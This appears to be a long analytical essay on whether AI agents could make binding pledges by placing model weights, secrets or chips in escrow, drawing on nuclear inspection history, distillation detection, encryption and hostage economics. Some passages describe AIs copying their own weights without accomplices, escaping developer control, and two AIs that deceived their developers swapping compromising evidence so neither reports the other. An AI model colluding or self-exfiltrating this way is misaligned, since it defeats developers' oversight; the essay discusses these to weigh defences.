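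A family that contains every network of a given size is probably not learnable, because some of those networks compute ciphers, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. But if the family contains only models that light training of a known base model could produce, the learner starts with most of the answer and may need far fewer questions. Real language models are not ciphers, and experiments in which students imitate particular teachers don't establish how the work required grows across a whole family.

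The other difficulty is that a small δ does not guarantee a good replacement. Like the substitute that always says "no", a distilled student could agree with its teacher on nearly every common prompt and still lack the rare skills or habits that A mostly cares about.

Copy-protection could at best stop A from keeping an exact backup of the pledged model, and A could still distil it. The pledge might still bind A if it had yet to pay for the distillation. But A has to question the model before handing it over, and if it has also trained the student model by then, that cost no longer deters it. Copy-protection would therefore help most with models that are hard to distil.

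### The origin problem

A more basic obstacle applies even to a model that nobody can learn. Training runs on ordinary chips and produces weights as ordinary numbers, which someone then has to encode in a quantum state. A could have copied the weights before they were encoded.

The no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent a second copy here, because it restricts only people who don't know the state. Whoever encoded the weights started from a full description of them and can use it to prepare a second state. In Aaronson's definition of copy-protection, the vendor has such a description. This is fine for a software company, whose customers don't mind if it keeps the source code. In a weights pledge, however, the vendor would be A, the same party suspected of making copies.

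Quantum money offers a way around this that weights can't easily use. In quantum lightning, a type that Sattath describes, anyone can make a banknote, but a measurement gives it a random serial number, and even the maker can't produce a second banknote with the same number. This works because a banknote can have any serial number. Weights, however, are valuable because training has shaped them for a purpose, and the result of that training first exists as ordinary data, which can be copied.

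B could ask a neutral party to train the model and encode it without giving A the ordinary weights. That party would have to account for every checkpoint and erase any records that would let someone replay the training. If A or its developer had already trained the model, someone would have to trace every copy made before the encoding. Anyone who could do that could probably also check for ordinary copies during the six months of the pledge, so the quantum encoding would only save B from having to keep checking.

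## What would have to be verified to make a weights pledge exclusive?

Before B could treat A's pledge as exclusive, someone would have to establish all six claims in this table, which takes more than tracing old copies.

| Claim | Available evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The escrowed file is the model A says it is | A fingerprint of the weights from the end of training; test questions | Says nothing about how much A values the model |
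| No exact copy exists elsewhere | Access logs, interviews, searches of known machines | A drive that nobody mentions |
| The data, code and logs needed for replay are gone or under guard | Records of who ran the training and where | A training log can be small enough to email |
| No adequate successor exists, and A can't distil one from saved outputs | Tests that recognise derived models; records of past outputs | Inspectors need the suspect model; users and rivals may hold outputs |
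| All of this stays true until the agreement ends | Cameras, seals, repeated inspections | New training methods, new open models, theft |
| The holder can destroy the file | Control of the machine; a proof of secure erasure | The holder may hesitate, as Stephen did |

The escrowed file is fairly easy to identify. If the training machines compute a fingerprint of the weights when the run ends, the holder can check that the file it receives has the same fingerprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stronger version for treaties. A protected area on the chip fingerprints the model during training, testing and everyday use, so inspectors can confirm that it is the same model each time. Inspectors can also rerun part of the training to check that the weights really came from it. Scher and Thiergart thought this technology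 was close to ready, but were unsure whether existing AI chips were secure enough.

Destroying the file is easy too, since the holder can shred the drive. The other claims are harder because they concern places the holder doesn't control.

### Searching after the fact

If A trained the model in the ordinary way and only later decided to pledge it, inspectors would have to work out where every copy went, possibly over several years.

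The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, faced a similar task in South Africa. In September 1991 South Africa agreed to put its nuclear material under inspection, and the next month it handed over an inventory. The agency's member states asked it to check that the inventory was complete, which is harder than checking that the listed material exists.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that during the search, inspectors visited every site they asked to see, took environmental samples and audited the plants' records. Many records went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years.

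The inspectors also calculated a balance of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with more of this isotope and a waste stream with less. The total uranium-235 going in should equal the total coming out, so a shortfall could mean somebody has hidden some. Records of electricity use gave a separate check on how much the older plant could have produced.

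The balances for both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. The older plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which was worth little. The inspectors thought poor accounting might explain the discrepancies and reported that they had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country once had nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six devices and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before signing the agreement. By the day before the announcement, it had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents.

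In 1992 the inspectors had visited an air force range in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. The range turned out to have two shafts that South Africa had dug for underground tests and abandoned in 1977, two years before it completed its first device. The 1992 finding may well have been true, but it did not reveal the site's purpose.

By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions, and its team had examined many thousands of operating records from the older plant. The discrepancy there had shrunk enough for the agency to call it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The agency had not yet explained the discrepancy at the other plant, which made only low-enriched uranium. Its director general later described the report's language about the weapons programme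 as "carefully drafted wording".

With a cooperative government, good records and almost two years of work, inspectors could say that a declaration was consistent with everything they had seen. That was useful because uranium is scarce and nobody can duplicate it. Every kilogram of highly enriched uranium had to be made from the feed, in a plant of limited capacity, using electricity. Small accounting errors were also tolerable, because a bomb takes kilograms of the material.

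Copying weights leaves the original intact and uses negligible electricity, so no shortfall would reveal that a copy had been made. Even a small discrepancy matters, because one hidden copy is enough to make the pledge non-exclusive.

Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, is the closest equivalent to a uranium balance. A data centre's operator declares what its chips were used for, and inspectors check that the declared work leaves too few spare chip-hours for a secret training run. This could show B that A hadn't replayed the training or trained a large successor in that data centre, but not that nobody had copied the weights, because copying a file takes hardly any chip time.

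The agency's definition of destruction applies better to weights. Its team advised South Africa that a weapon component counted as destroyed only if nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than by redesigning or rebuilding it. Weights would then count as destroyed only if replacing them would cost A as much as starting again. Shredding the holder's drive would not meet this standard if A still had a backup, or a checkpoint from 90% of the way through training.

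### How small risks add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's history includes 200 occasions when a copy could have escaped, such as a transfer between sites, a routine backup or the repair of a failed drive. If each carries an independent 0.5% risk, the chance that no copy ever escaped is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

In the cluster example, B should lend only if the chance of a hidden copy is below 20%. If A has 200 occasions, the risk on each must be below about 0.11%, or one in 900. If the risk on each were 0.5%, A could have at most 44 occasions. If B stood to lose 990 instead of 40, it could accept a total risk of only 1%, or about one in 20,000 on each of the 200 occasions.

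These figures may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a stolen copy is no use to A unless A can get it back. But they also assume that leaks are accidental, and a giver that wants a secret copy can deliberately make one on the least secure of the 200 occasions.

A search that finds nothing should lower B's estimate of the chance that a copy exists, but how far depends on how likely the search was to find one. Out of 1,000 givers with this history, about 633 would have a copy somewhere. Suppose inspectors catch 543 of them. The other 90 pass the inspection along with the 367 that have no copy, so just under 20% of those that pass are hiding one. The search therefore has to catch about six in every seven hidden copies before B should lend. It's hard to see how inspectors could find that many when a copy could be on a drive in a drawer in another country.

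### Custody from the start

A and B could instead agree on a jointly watched facility before training begins. Inspectors from both sides would register every chip and drive, put cameras on them, and keep the checkpoints and training logs inside. At the end, they would fingerprint the weights and move them into escrow. Both sides would have watched the training, so nobody would have to reconstruct the model's history.

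Scher and Thiergart recommend something similar for a different purpose, monitoring every running copy of a model. They think the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights in a few watched locations. An ordinary data centre tries to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, but they note that security at these locations would have to withstand insiders too, including the developer itself.

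A slow connection to the outside would help by slowing down a leak. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can still answer questions in text but can't usefully join a training run elsewhere. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, or roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, the file for Kimi K3 would take about six months to get out, which is as long as A's pledge lasts, even if nothing else used the connection.

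The limit protects much less against distillation. By the earlier estimate, 16 million exchanges with a model come to about 160 gigabytes of text, which could pass through the same connection in 19 days. If A can use the pledged model while it's in custody, A can also collect its answers. To prevent this, the facility would have to ration the answers as well as guard the weights, which would make the model less useful to A.

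Inspectors also couldn't rely on spot checks of what leaves the building. If 300 random checks find no violations, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. That may be good enough for a treaty about how states use AI. But if a data centre sends out 200 terabytes a month, 1% is two terabytes, enough to carry all of Kimi K3's weights.

Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative idea, in which a watched data centre runs one small part of a model, such as a single layer, and the rest runs anywhere, so nobody can use the model without that data centre. A pledge could work the same way. The holder would keep only that layer, and copies of the rest would not undermine the pledge. However, the missing layer would have to be very hard to reproduce. If A could record the layer's inputs and outputs, it could train a replacement, which would probably be much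 easier than distilling the whole model.

Custody also comes too late for any model that already exists. A would have to accept inspectors before training began, perhaps before it had a deal in mind, and could not use the model for ordinary work elsewhere. An honest A could easily lose more from these restrictions than the 20 it gains from the cluster deal.

Custody of the weights has to last as long as the agreement, but custody alone doesn't keep the pledge binding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could promise not to use a future lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once a state is much more powerful, and that a state's intentions can change. Both problems apply to A. If the cluster becomes more valuable to A during the six months, or A gets better at distillation,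 the pledge can stop binding even if the file stays in escrow. Inspectors would have to keep checking what A would gain by cheating and what it could use in place of the pledged weights.

### How ready are the tools?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible many verification methods are and how much time each would need. The last column applies their estimates to a weights pledge.

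| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | What B could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their owners | High | Under a year | Where a copy could run |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | High | Under a year | Whether people helped to make a copy |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High | 2–4 years | Whether registered chips have moved |
| Fingerprinting a model in training and use | Medium | 1–4 years | Whether the file is the right model |
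| Keeping weights in the data centre that trained them | Medium | 1–5 years | Whether exact copies could have left |

Scher and Thiergart thought a national government could have minimal versions of many methods within months, and sturdier ones within a few years, if it made developing them a priority. These estimates are rough and depend on somebody doing the work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but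 they expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Whistleblowers may be less useful against an AI than against a government. Baker and colleagues say that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. A developer probably needs a few engineers to keep a secret backup, and any of them might talk, whereas an AI that can copy its own weights may not need any accomplices.

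Verification would depend less on human loyalty if chips had built-in reporting. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of which model ran on the chip and what data it used. Inspectors could then check the chip's activity directly in that record instead of inferring it from power use or interviews.

Such a record is only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in some of Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. They also mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Designers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, so states might have to replace millions of AI chips. The same weakness affects checks on a chip's location. Servers can use a chip's reply time to work out how far away it is, but anyone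 who extracts the chip's secret key can make another machine reply in its place.

Searching for secret data centres is unlikely to fill the gap. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that a state could hide a site of that size. They think searches might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than twenty plants make them.

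Even 5,000 chips is far more than A would need to run a stored copy. At the same rate, a server with eight chips needs about ten kilowatts, roughly what nine homes use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that any authority could monitor all the hardware if a model ran on consumer machines. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Replaying or retraining a large model might take that much computing, so these methods could eventually help B rule out either. They were not designed to find a file on a drive or a single server running it.

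### Recognising a replacement

Suppose inspectors find a model on A's machines and want to know whether it came from the pledged one. A fingerprint identifies an exact copy, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. Researchers have developed looser tests, mainly to help companies recognise stolen models.

These tests work well when somebody has only modified the original weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models distribute their attention across a text. Its similarity score was at least 0.9879 for every pruned model (one with some weights removed), while some tests that compare the weights directly failed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similarity close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models it tested. However, inspectors may need to see inside the suspect model, which *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026)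 lists as a limitation of its own test for modified models.

A student model trained from scratch on the original's output can be much harder to recognise. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators. In one experiment, the owner trained a model on 50,000 images and kept secret which 5,000 it would use as evidence. A model reconstructs its training images slightly better than others, so unusually good reconstructions of the secret 5,000 point to a stolen copy.

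The test scored 0.982 on the original, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still scored at least 0.976 after the researchers fine-tuned the model or added random noise to its weights. They then trained a student from scratch on 50,000 pictures that the original had generated. The test scored 0.492 on the student, which had never seen the secret images.

Researchers have had more success with distilled language models, but under favourable conditions. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself by measuring each version's loss (lower is better) on text from several possible teachers.

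Comparing the suspect with its earlier version can change which model looks like the teacher. Suppose the suspect has a loss of 1.4 on the pledged model's text and 1.3 on another model's. Those losses alone suggest that the other model was the teacher. But if the earlier version had losses of 2.0 and 1.5, the suspect has improved by 0.6 on the pledged model's text and by only 0.2 on the other's, which suggests that the pledged model was the teacher.

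In controlled tests on 19 students with four candidate teachers, this method picked the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, the suspect's loss alone identified one teacher in 29% of cases and the other two in none, compared with 25% for random guessing. Rawat and colleagues tested students that had learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training, but A could use several teachers, train the student further, or refuse to hand over the earlier version.

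In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) instead trained their own comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and some without it. Their test detected every distilled student at a 2% significance level, but they tried it on only one pairing of small models.

Watermarks, which are slight statistical biases in a model's choice of words, can also help because a student can pick them up from the teacher's text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that its watermark reliably passed to students. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found the same for a watermark built into the teacher's weights, even though the student had a different architecture. But students of an unwatermarked teacher tested positive slightly more often than the intended 1%, so inspectors would have to allow for some false alarms.

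*Watermark Basins* (2026) lists several things that weaken this kind of test, including rewriting the teacher's text before training on it, training the student further, and testing it on a different subject. A could do the first two itself. The owner also has to add the watermark while it controls the model, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that a watermark can't protect text collected before it was added. Companies use watermarks to catch people who copy their models, but in a weights pledge the owner is A, which has no wish to be caught, so B would need a jointly watched facility that watermarked every answer from the first day.

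If A pledges one of several variants of a model, inspectors also may not know whether a student learned from that variant or from another that A was free to use. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that neighbouring variants of the same model could be hard to tell apart.

Even with a perfect test of descent, B could not tell whether a model is an adequate replacement. A distilled student might be too weak to be much use to A, while a model that somebody trained independently might do everything A needs. B would have to test what a suspect model can do as well as where it came from. B also needs a model to test, so these tests can't find one that A has in storage or one that A has yet to train from saved answers.

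### Could AIs do the inspecting?

An AI inspector might do much better than a human team. Scher and Thiergart discuss building one that both sides trust. It would read one side's code, data and weights and report only its conclusion to the other side, to avoid leaking secrets. They rate the feasibility of this type of work as medium and estimate that it is one to four years away. They also warn that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist manipulation.

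An AI inspector could read every log, whereas the team in South Africa had so many records that it checked them for consistency at random and studied only certain periods in detail. The inspector could also try to build a replacement for the pledged model from A's saved outputs and old checkpoints, then report how much the attempt cost and how good the result was. This would give B an estimate of c and f that didn't depend on A's word. It might be the most useful thing the inspector could do, because B can't get that estimate from a search for copies.

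An inspector could not detect a drive that A had unplugged and moved elsewhere, and no exchange of messages can prove deletion. Each inspection that involves reading the weights also gives the inspector another chance to leak them.

Better AI would also help the side that is hiding things. Scher and Thiergart compare today's most serious state hacking operations, which have the equivalent of about 1,000 people, to future ones with 100,000 AIs that match or exceed human experts. They doubt that methods designed for the present would withstand such operations, and they think it is probably futile to try to design methods now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

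An inspector that understood A's weights and memory well enough could perhaps find out whether A remembers hiding a copy. But it could probably also find out whether A intends to leave the cluster on time, in which case B would need a hostage less. B might still want one in case A changed its mind during the six months. The inspector could learn only about the copies A knew of, which may not include its developer's backups.

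## What changes when the holder can copy the weights too?

So far B has had to worry that A kept a copy of the pledged weights. A has the same worry about the holder, which receives the whole file and can copy it just as easily.

The return problem is that A can keep its word and get its weights back without regaining exclusive possession of them, because B may have kept a perfect copy. A can't detect that copy any more than B can detect A's backups. Human hostages can't be copied, so a holder that releases one keeps nothing. An article from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, mentions a British custom, now only ceremonial, in which a member of Parliament stays at Buckingham Palace as a hostage while the monarch gives the annual speech to Parliament, and goes home once the monarch is safely back.

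How much A is harmed by the holder copying the model depends on why A values it. Suppose 40 of the file's 100 units of value depend on nobody else having it, perhaps because A uses it to sell a service no rival can offer. If the holder copies the file and sells the same service, A loses 40 even if it leaves the cluster on time. The deal was worth only 20 to A, so A should refuse to pledge if it thinks the chance of this is more than 50%.

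Copying also weakens the pledge. A loses the 40 units that came from exclusivity whether or not it cheats, so only the remaining 60 can deter it. That still exceeds the temptation of 30, but if exclusivity accounted for 75 of the 100 units, the remaining 25 would be too little to deter cheating. An AI that cares about the model for its own sake might also object to a stranger running it or retraining it for other purposes.

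### Precious to the giver, useless to the holder

Friedman's rice buyer left his son instead of a cash deposit because the seller had no use for the boy. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985, reworking his 1983 argument) gives the same advice as a fairy tale. A king who loves two daughters equally and has to leave one as a hostage should offer the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

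Williamson's model also shows why a holder might want a hostage it can use. A supplier has to buy special tools before the buyer knows how much it needs the product. If the buyer cancels, the supplier is stuck with the tools, so it charges more to cover the risk. To get a lower price, the buyer can post a hostage that it forfeits if it cancels. The hostage is worth h to the buyer and a fraction α of that to the supplier. At a price p, the buyer cancels if the product turns out to be worth less than p − h to it. If m is the chance of this, v the cost of making the product and k the cost of the tools, the supplier breaks even when

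(1 − m)p + mαh = (1 − m)v + k

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, the tools cost $10, and making the product costs $20. The prices follow from applying Williamson's equation to these made-up numbers.

| Hostage | Price | Chance that the buyer cancels |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.51 | 36% |
| Worth $10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier | $32.98 | 23% |
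| Worth $10 to both | $30.00 | 20% |

Both hostages discourage cancellation, but the one the supplier can use helps more because it also compensates the supplier. The buyer then cancels only when the product is worth less than the $20 it costs to make. On these figures the best hostage is money. But Williamson points out that a supplier that can keep the money has a reason to provoke a cancellation or to claim one on a technicality. It might even pretend to have bought the tools.

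The holder faces a similar temptation if it can run the weights. Suppose B is the holder, and the model is worth 30 to B if A has it too and 60 if A doesn't. Once B has copied the file, it gains another 30 if it has an excuse to destroy the original. B could create that excuse by refusing to take the cluster back until the deadline had passed, then accusing A of overstaying.

B can also profit without accusing anyone. A holder has to default to keep a cash deposit, and the giver will notice. In Raub's models, too, B can gain from the hostage only after A forfeits it. But a holder of weights can copy them on the first day, keep every promise it made and return the file on time.

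### Locking the file

A can make the file useless to the holder by encrypting it:

1. A encrypts the weights with a 32-byte key, sends the holder the encrypted file and keeps the key. A must not keep any other copy of the weights, encrypted or not.
2. If A breaks its promise, the holder deletes the file, and A is left with a key that opens nothing.
3. If A keeps its promise, the holder returns the file. A decrypts it and deletes the key, so any copy the holder kept stays locked.

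Deleting a key works in the last step because A is the one who wants the holder's copy to stay locked, and A has no reason to deceive itself. Deletion couldn't convince B that A had given up a file.

The lock protects the weights only while the key is secure. The holder could try to steal the key during the six months, or keep its copy for years in the hope that someone breaks the encryption. An honest A would also lose the model if it lost the key.

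The holder can also demand a ransom for a file it can't decrypt, because A would pay up to 100 to get the file back. Friedman's rice seller could have tried to ransom the son in the same way. To prevent this, A and B can divide control over the file so that no single holder can withhold it.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out in 1979, splits a key into pieces called shares. In a two-of-three scheme, any two shares recover the key, and one alone reveals nothing about it. As a small example, suppose the secret is 4 on a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10. Moving forward from 4 in steps of a random size, say 5, gives the three shares, 9, 3 and 8. Anyone with the first two can see that the step from 9 to 3 is 5 hours, and go back 5 from 9 to find the secret. Someone with only the 9 can't rule out any hour, because each possible secret fits some step size. A real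 key needs a vastly larger clock.

To pledge its weights, A first encrypts them with its own key. A neutral escrow agent then encrypts the result again, splits the second key into three shares for A, B and itself, and erases the whole key. All three store the doubly encrypted file, so nobody can destroy it by deleting one copy.

| Who acts | Can they use the model? | Can they destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
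| A alone | No | Yes, by deleting its own key |
| B alone | No | No |
| The agent alone | No | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A and the agent | Yes | Yes |
| B and the agent | No | Yes, by deleting their shares |

If A leaves the cluster on time, the agent can help A open the file even if B objects, so B can't hold the file to ransom or get it destroyed with a false accusation. If the agent goes out of business, A and B can still open it together. If A overstays, B and the agent delete their shares.

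A needs its own key because B and the agent must be able to punish A together. Without that key, the two shares they use to punish A would also let them run the model.

B's weak point is the agent. After a breach, A needs only the agent's share to recover the model and would pay up to 100 for it. B can be sure it has deleted its own share, but it has to trust the agent to delete the other. B could ask for several agents and a higher threshold, which would make bribery harder but also make an honest A more likely to be unable to recover its file.

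### What is in the box?

Good encryption makes any file look like random noise, so A could pledge actual noise. Searching A's machines wouldn't expose the trick, because inspectors would find no other copy of the pledged file whether it was noise or an irreplaceable model.

The holder therefore needs separate proof of the contents, such as a comparison with a fingerprint from the end of training, but it doesn't have to see the whole file. Suppose A splits two terabytes of weights into two million blocks and encrypts each with a different key. Before adding the second layer of encryption, the agent picks 460 blocks at random, as in a proof of retrievability, and A reveals their keys. The agent will very probably notice if more than 1% of the blocks are fake, but it sees only 460 megabytes, far too little to run the model.

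This shows that A has pledged a particular model, but not that A values it. B might want to test what the model can do, but somebody would have to run it unencrypted on a machine that A trusts not to keep a copy.

In Williamson's terms, encryption sets α to zero, which protects A from a greedy holder but also leaves B without compensation if A overstays. If B needs compensation, A has to offer something else alongside the file.

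### A pledge that B is supposed to read

All this effort goes into stopping the holder from reading the weights. A could instead make a disclosure pledge, in which it gives B something that would hurt A if others saw it, and B reveals it if A breaks the agreement.

Schelling's prisoner guarantees his silence by giving the kidnapper material for blackmail. He still has the information after sharing it, but he risks its secrecy, and the kidnapper needs only one copy to make it public.

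A could give B a copy of its weights and go on working as before. B could run the copy in private and try millions of inputs until it found some that made A malfunction or give in too easily when bargaining. B might also find skills that A had hidden from its developer. A's plans are more likely to be in its notes and logs than in its weights, so A might have to hand those over too.

Backups don't weaken this pledge. If A would lose D from disclosure, the pledge binds when D is larger than the temptation, however many copies A has or could make. It even helps that A keeps running, because a weakness in a model that nobody uses is hardly worth exploiting. B can judge the pledge by examining the weights it received, and no longer has to prove that A has no backups. An open-weight model is still a poor candidate, since anyone can already study it.

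### How criminals do it

*Codes of the Underworld* (Gambetta, 2009) has a chapter called "Information as hostage". Criminals can't take a cheating partner to court, but they can hold evidence against each other. Two people who know about each other's violent acts can both use that knowledge if they fall out, as Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) explains.

*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) collects examples from other areas of life. Some gangs make recruits confess to a crime or commit one. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, asks new members for an embarrassing secret. The head of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, advised customers who wanted a discreet affair to choose someone with as much to lose as they had.

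Compromising information is easier to move, hide and store than a person, and it puts the giver at risk rather than a relative. John Marshal might have kept his word if Stephen had held evidence that could get John hanged, instead of holding John's son.

The threat works only if the people who punish such behaviour are likely to act once they hear about it and unlikely to find out on their own. The partners don't have to enforce their arrangement themselves, because authorities who don't know about it do so for them.

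Active mafiosi are hard to interview, as Washington Monthly notes, so Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna. Two players each decided whether to join a venture. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided which of them controlled the proceeds. That player could share, which gave each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other €1 down.

After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the others "doves". In later rounds, some players could penalise a partner who had been revealed as a hawk. The penalty took €4 from the hawk, twice the €2 temptation to cheat, and cost the player who imposed it €0.50.

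When hawks could choose whether to reveal their label, those who did so cooperated with each other about as often as doves did. Without the penalty, hawks mostly cheated each other. But hawks were less willing to reveal themselves when their partner could punish them for it, even though a hawk had to be open to punishment to be trusted. Gambetta and Przepiorka conclude that most hawks were unsophisticated opportunists and only a few saw the advantage of revealing themselves. Because those few chose to do so, they may also differ from other hawks in other ways. An AI might see the advantage more readily than a student in a lab, but nobody has tested this with weights.

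The criminal version is also more worrying for AI oversight. Two AIs that had both deceived their developers could exchange the evidence, and neither could then safely report the other. Gambetta and Przepiorka's conditions suggest that such bonds weaken when the authorities look for offences themselves instead of waiting for a report, or when they offer leniency to a partner who informs on the others. Developers could use both methods as a defence.

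### Will the secret keep its value?

A's secret has to remain damaging until A decides whether to leave the cluster. Suppose the harm to A from disclosure starts at 100 and halves every two months as A's rivals change their methods and newer models replace A. After about three and a half months it drops below the temptation of 30. By the end of the six months it is 12.5, too little to deter A from overstaying.

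Somebody else might also discover A's weakness. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that it will become public anyway, B's disclosure would add only 25 to A's expected loss. AI developers search for weaknesses in their own models, so the weakness may not stay secret for long.

A can also change itself, whereas Schelling's prisoner can't undo his crime. Once A retrains to remove a weakness, B's copy no longer matches A. B could insist that A run the same weights for the whole six months and have an inspector check their fingerprint, but then A couldn't fix its flaws or make other improvements during that time.

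Evidence of past misconduct lasts longer, because retraining doesn't change what A did. But the evidence is useful only if somebody can punish A for the misconduct. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that compromising information is no use between partners who are immune to enforcement. An AI that has escaped its developer's control may have nobody to fear, and a state may not care that its AI has deceived a rival. Anyone who would gain from attacking A can exploit a weakness, so a weakness can be useful even when no authority would punish A.

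### Will B keep it secret?

The file is a threat to A because somebody, possibly B, could use it. B could exploit A's weaknesses quietly or sell them to a rival. It could also wait until A had left the cluster on time, then threaten to publish unless A stayed away for another six months. Gambetta and Przepiorka warn that when a deal ends, it can be hard to ensure that no copies of the evidence remain. The return problem is worse here than with an ordinary pledge, because A would have to get back B's knowledge.

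If B gives A an equally damaging secret, both have a reason to stay silent. But neither wants to go first, and sending the weights in instalments doesn't help much, because an incomplete copy of a model is of little use until nearly all of it has arrived. The side that sends last can stop before sending its final instalment. A neutral agent could collect both files and release them together.

The two-of-three scheme is another way to restrain B. If A leaves out its own layer of encryption, B and the agent can open the file together but neither can open it alone. That was a flaw when the aim was to destroy the file, but here it means that B learns nothing unless the agent agrees that A has broken its promise. However, B can no longer judge the secret by reading it. The agent would have to examine it for B, and A would have to trust the agent to forget what it saw.

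Disclosure is also harder to undo than deletion if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a technical fault keeps A on the cluster past the deadline and the agent wrongly blames A. A may be able to rebuild a deleted model at some cost, but nobody can make a disclosed secret private again. Publishing the weights of a powerful model could also hurt people outside the agreement, since criminals could download the model and remove its safeguards. B might be no more willing to do that over an overdue cluster than Stephen was to hang William, and A could count on this reluctance when deciding whether to leave. A narrower threat, such as sending the evidence only to A's developer, would be easier to believe.

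## What could AIs pledge that cannot be copied?

So far A has offered only files and secrets. It could instead pledge something that can't be copied, such as computer chips, money or control of its own assets.

Such a pledge works only if A cannot copy what it pledges, the holder can destroy or withhold it, and the loss to A would exceed the temptation, which is 30 in the cluster example.

| What A pledges | Can A duplicate it? | Can the holder destroy or withhold it? | Is the loss large enough? |
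|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Only the holder's copy | Not if A has a backup |
| AI chips | No, but A may be able to buy more | Yes, if A can't reach them | Depends on their number and remaining life |
| Money on a shared ledger | No | Yes | Yes, if A has enough to deposit |
| All its assets, given to a jointly built machine | No | Yes | Yes, unless A can regain them |
| Reputation | No | B can damage it, but nobody holds it | Only if starting again under a new name is costly |

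### Computing hardware

Chips are a natural candidate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are physical, countable and made by very few suppliers.

Patell and Guest suggest a pledge of this kind to back an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival. The United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise.

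The holder would have to decide when to return the assets. If it returned them on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore look for an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it. They suggest that the United States house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over, and train and run its models there remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the holder could keep the assets for a long period after the United States reached some threshold in AI development, which would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up.

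It's also hard to decide how large a pledge to ask for. A government may refuse to hand over a large one, but a small one won't deter a country that powerful AI has made rich. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest pledging something that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the pledge as the economy grows.

Finally, a country strong enough to crush its rivals might take its assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time. Patell and Guest also mention a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets when it detected a first strike. It would act without the hesitation King Stephen showed, but a false alarm might trigger it. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like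 this today.

Harack and colleagues describe a similar use for a neutral data centre run by a third country or an international body and inspected by both sides. States could move their chips there gradually and in step with each other, so that each would lose more by leaving the agreement. The host could still take the building by force. With several sites in different countries, no single host could extract concessions by threatening to shut its site down.

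### What changes when the parties are AIs

A state that gained overwhelming power might have almost unlimited reasons to break its word. The temptation in the cluster deal is only 30, so a modest pledge could be enough.

Suppose A controls a second site, a quarter the size of the cluster, with three years of useful life left. Six more months on the whole cluster are worth 30 to A, so six months at the smaller site are worth about 7.5, and three years are worth 45. When A has to decide, after six months, whether to leave the cluster, the site's remaining two and a half years are worth 37.5. That is more than 30, so the pledge binds. If A had to decide after a year instead, the remaining two years would be worth exactly 30, and the pledge would not bind because the site has to be worth more than that.

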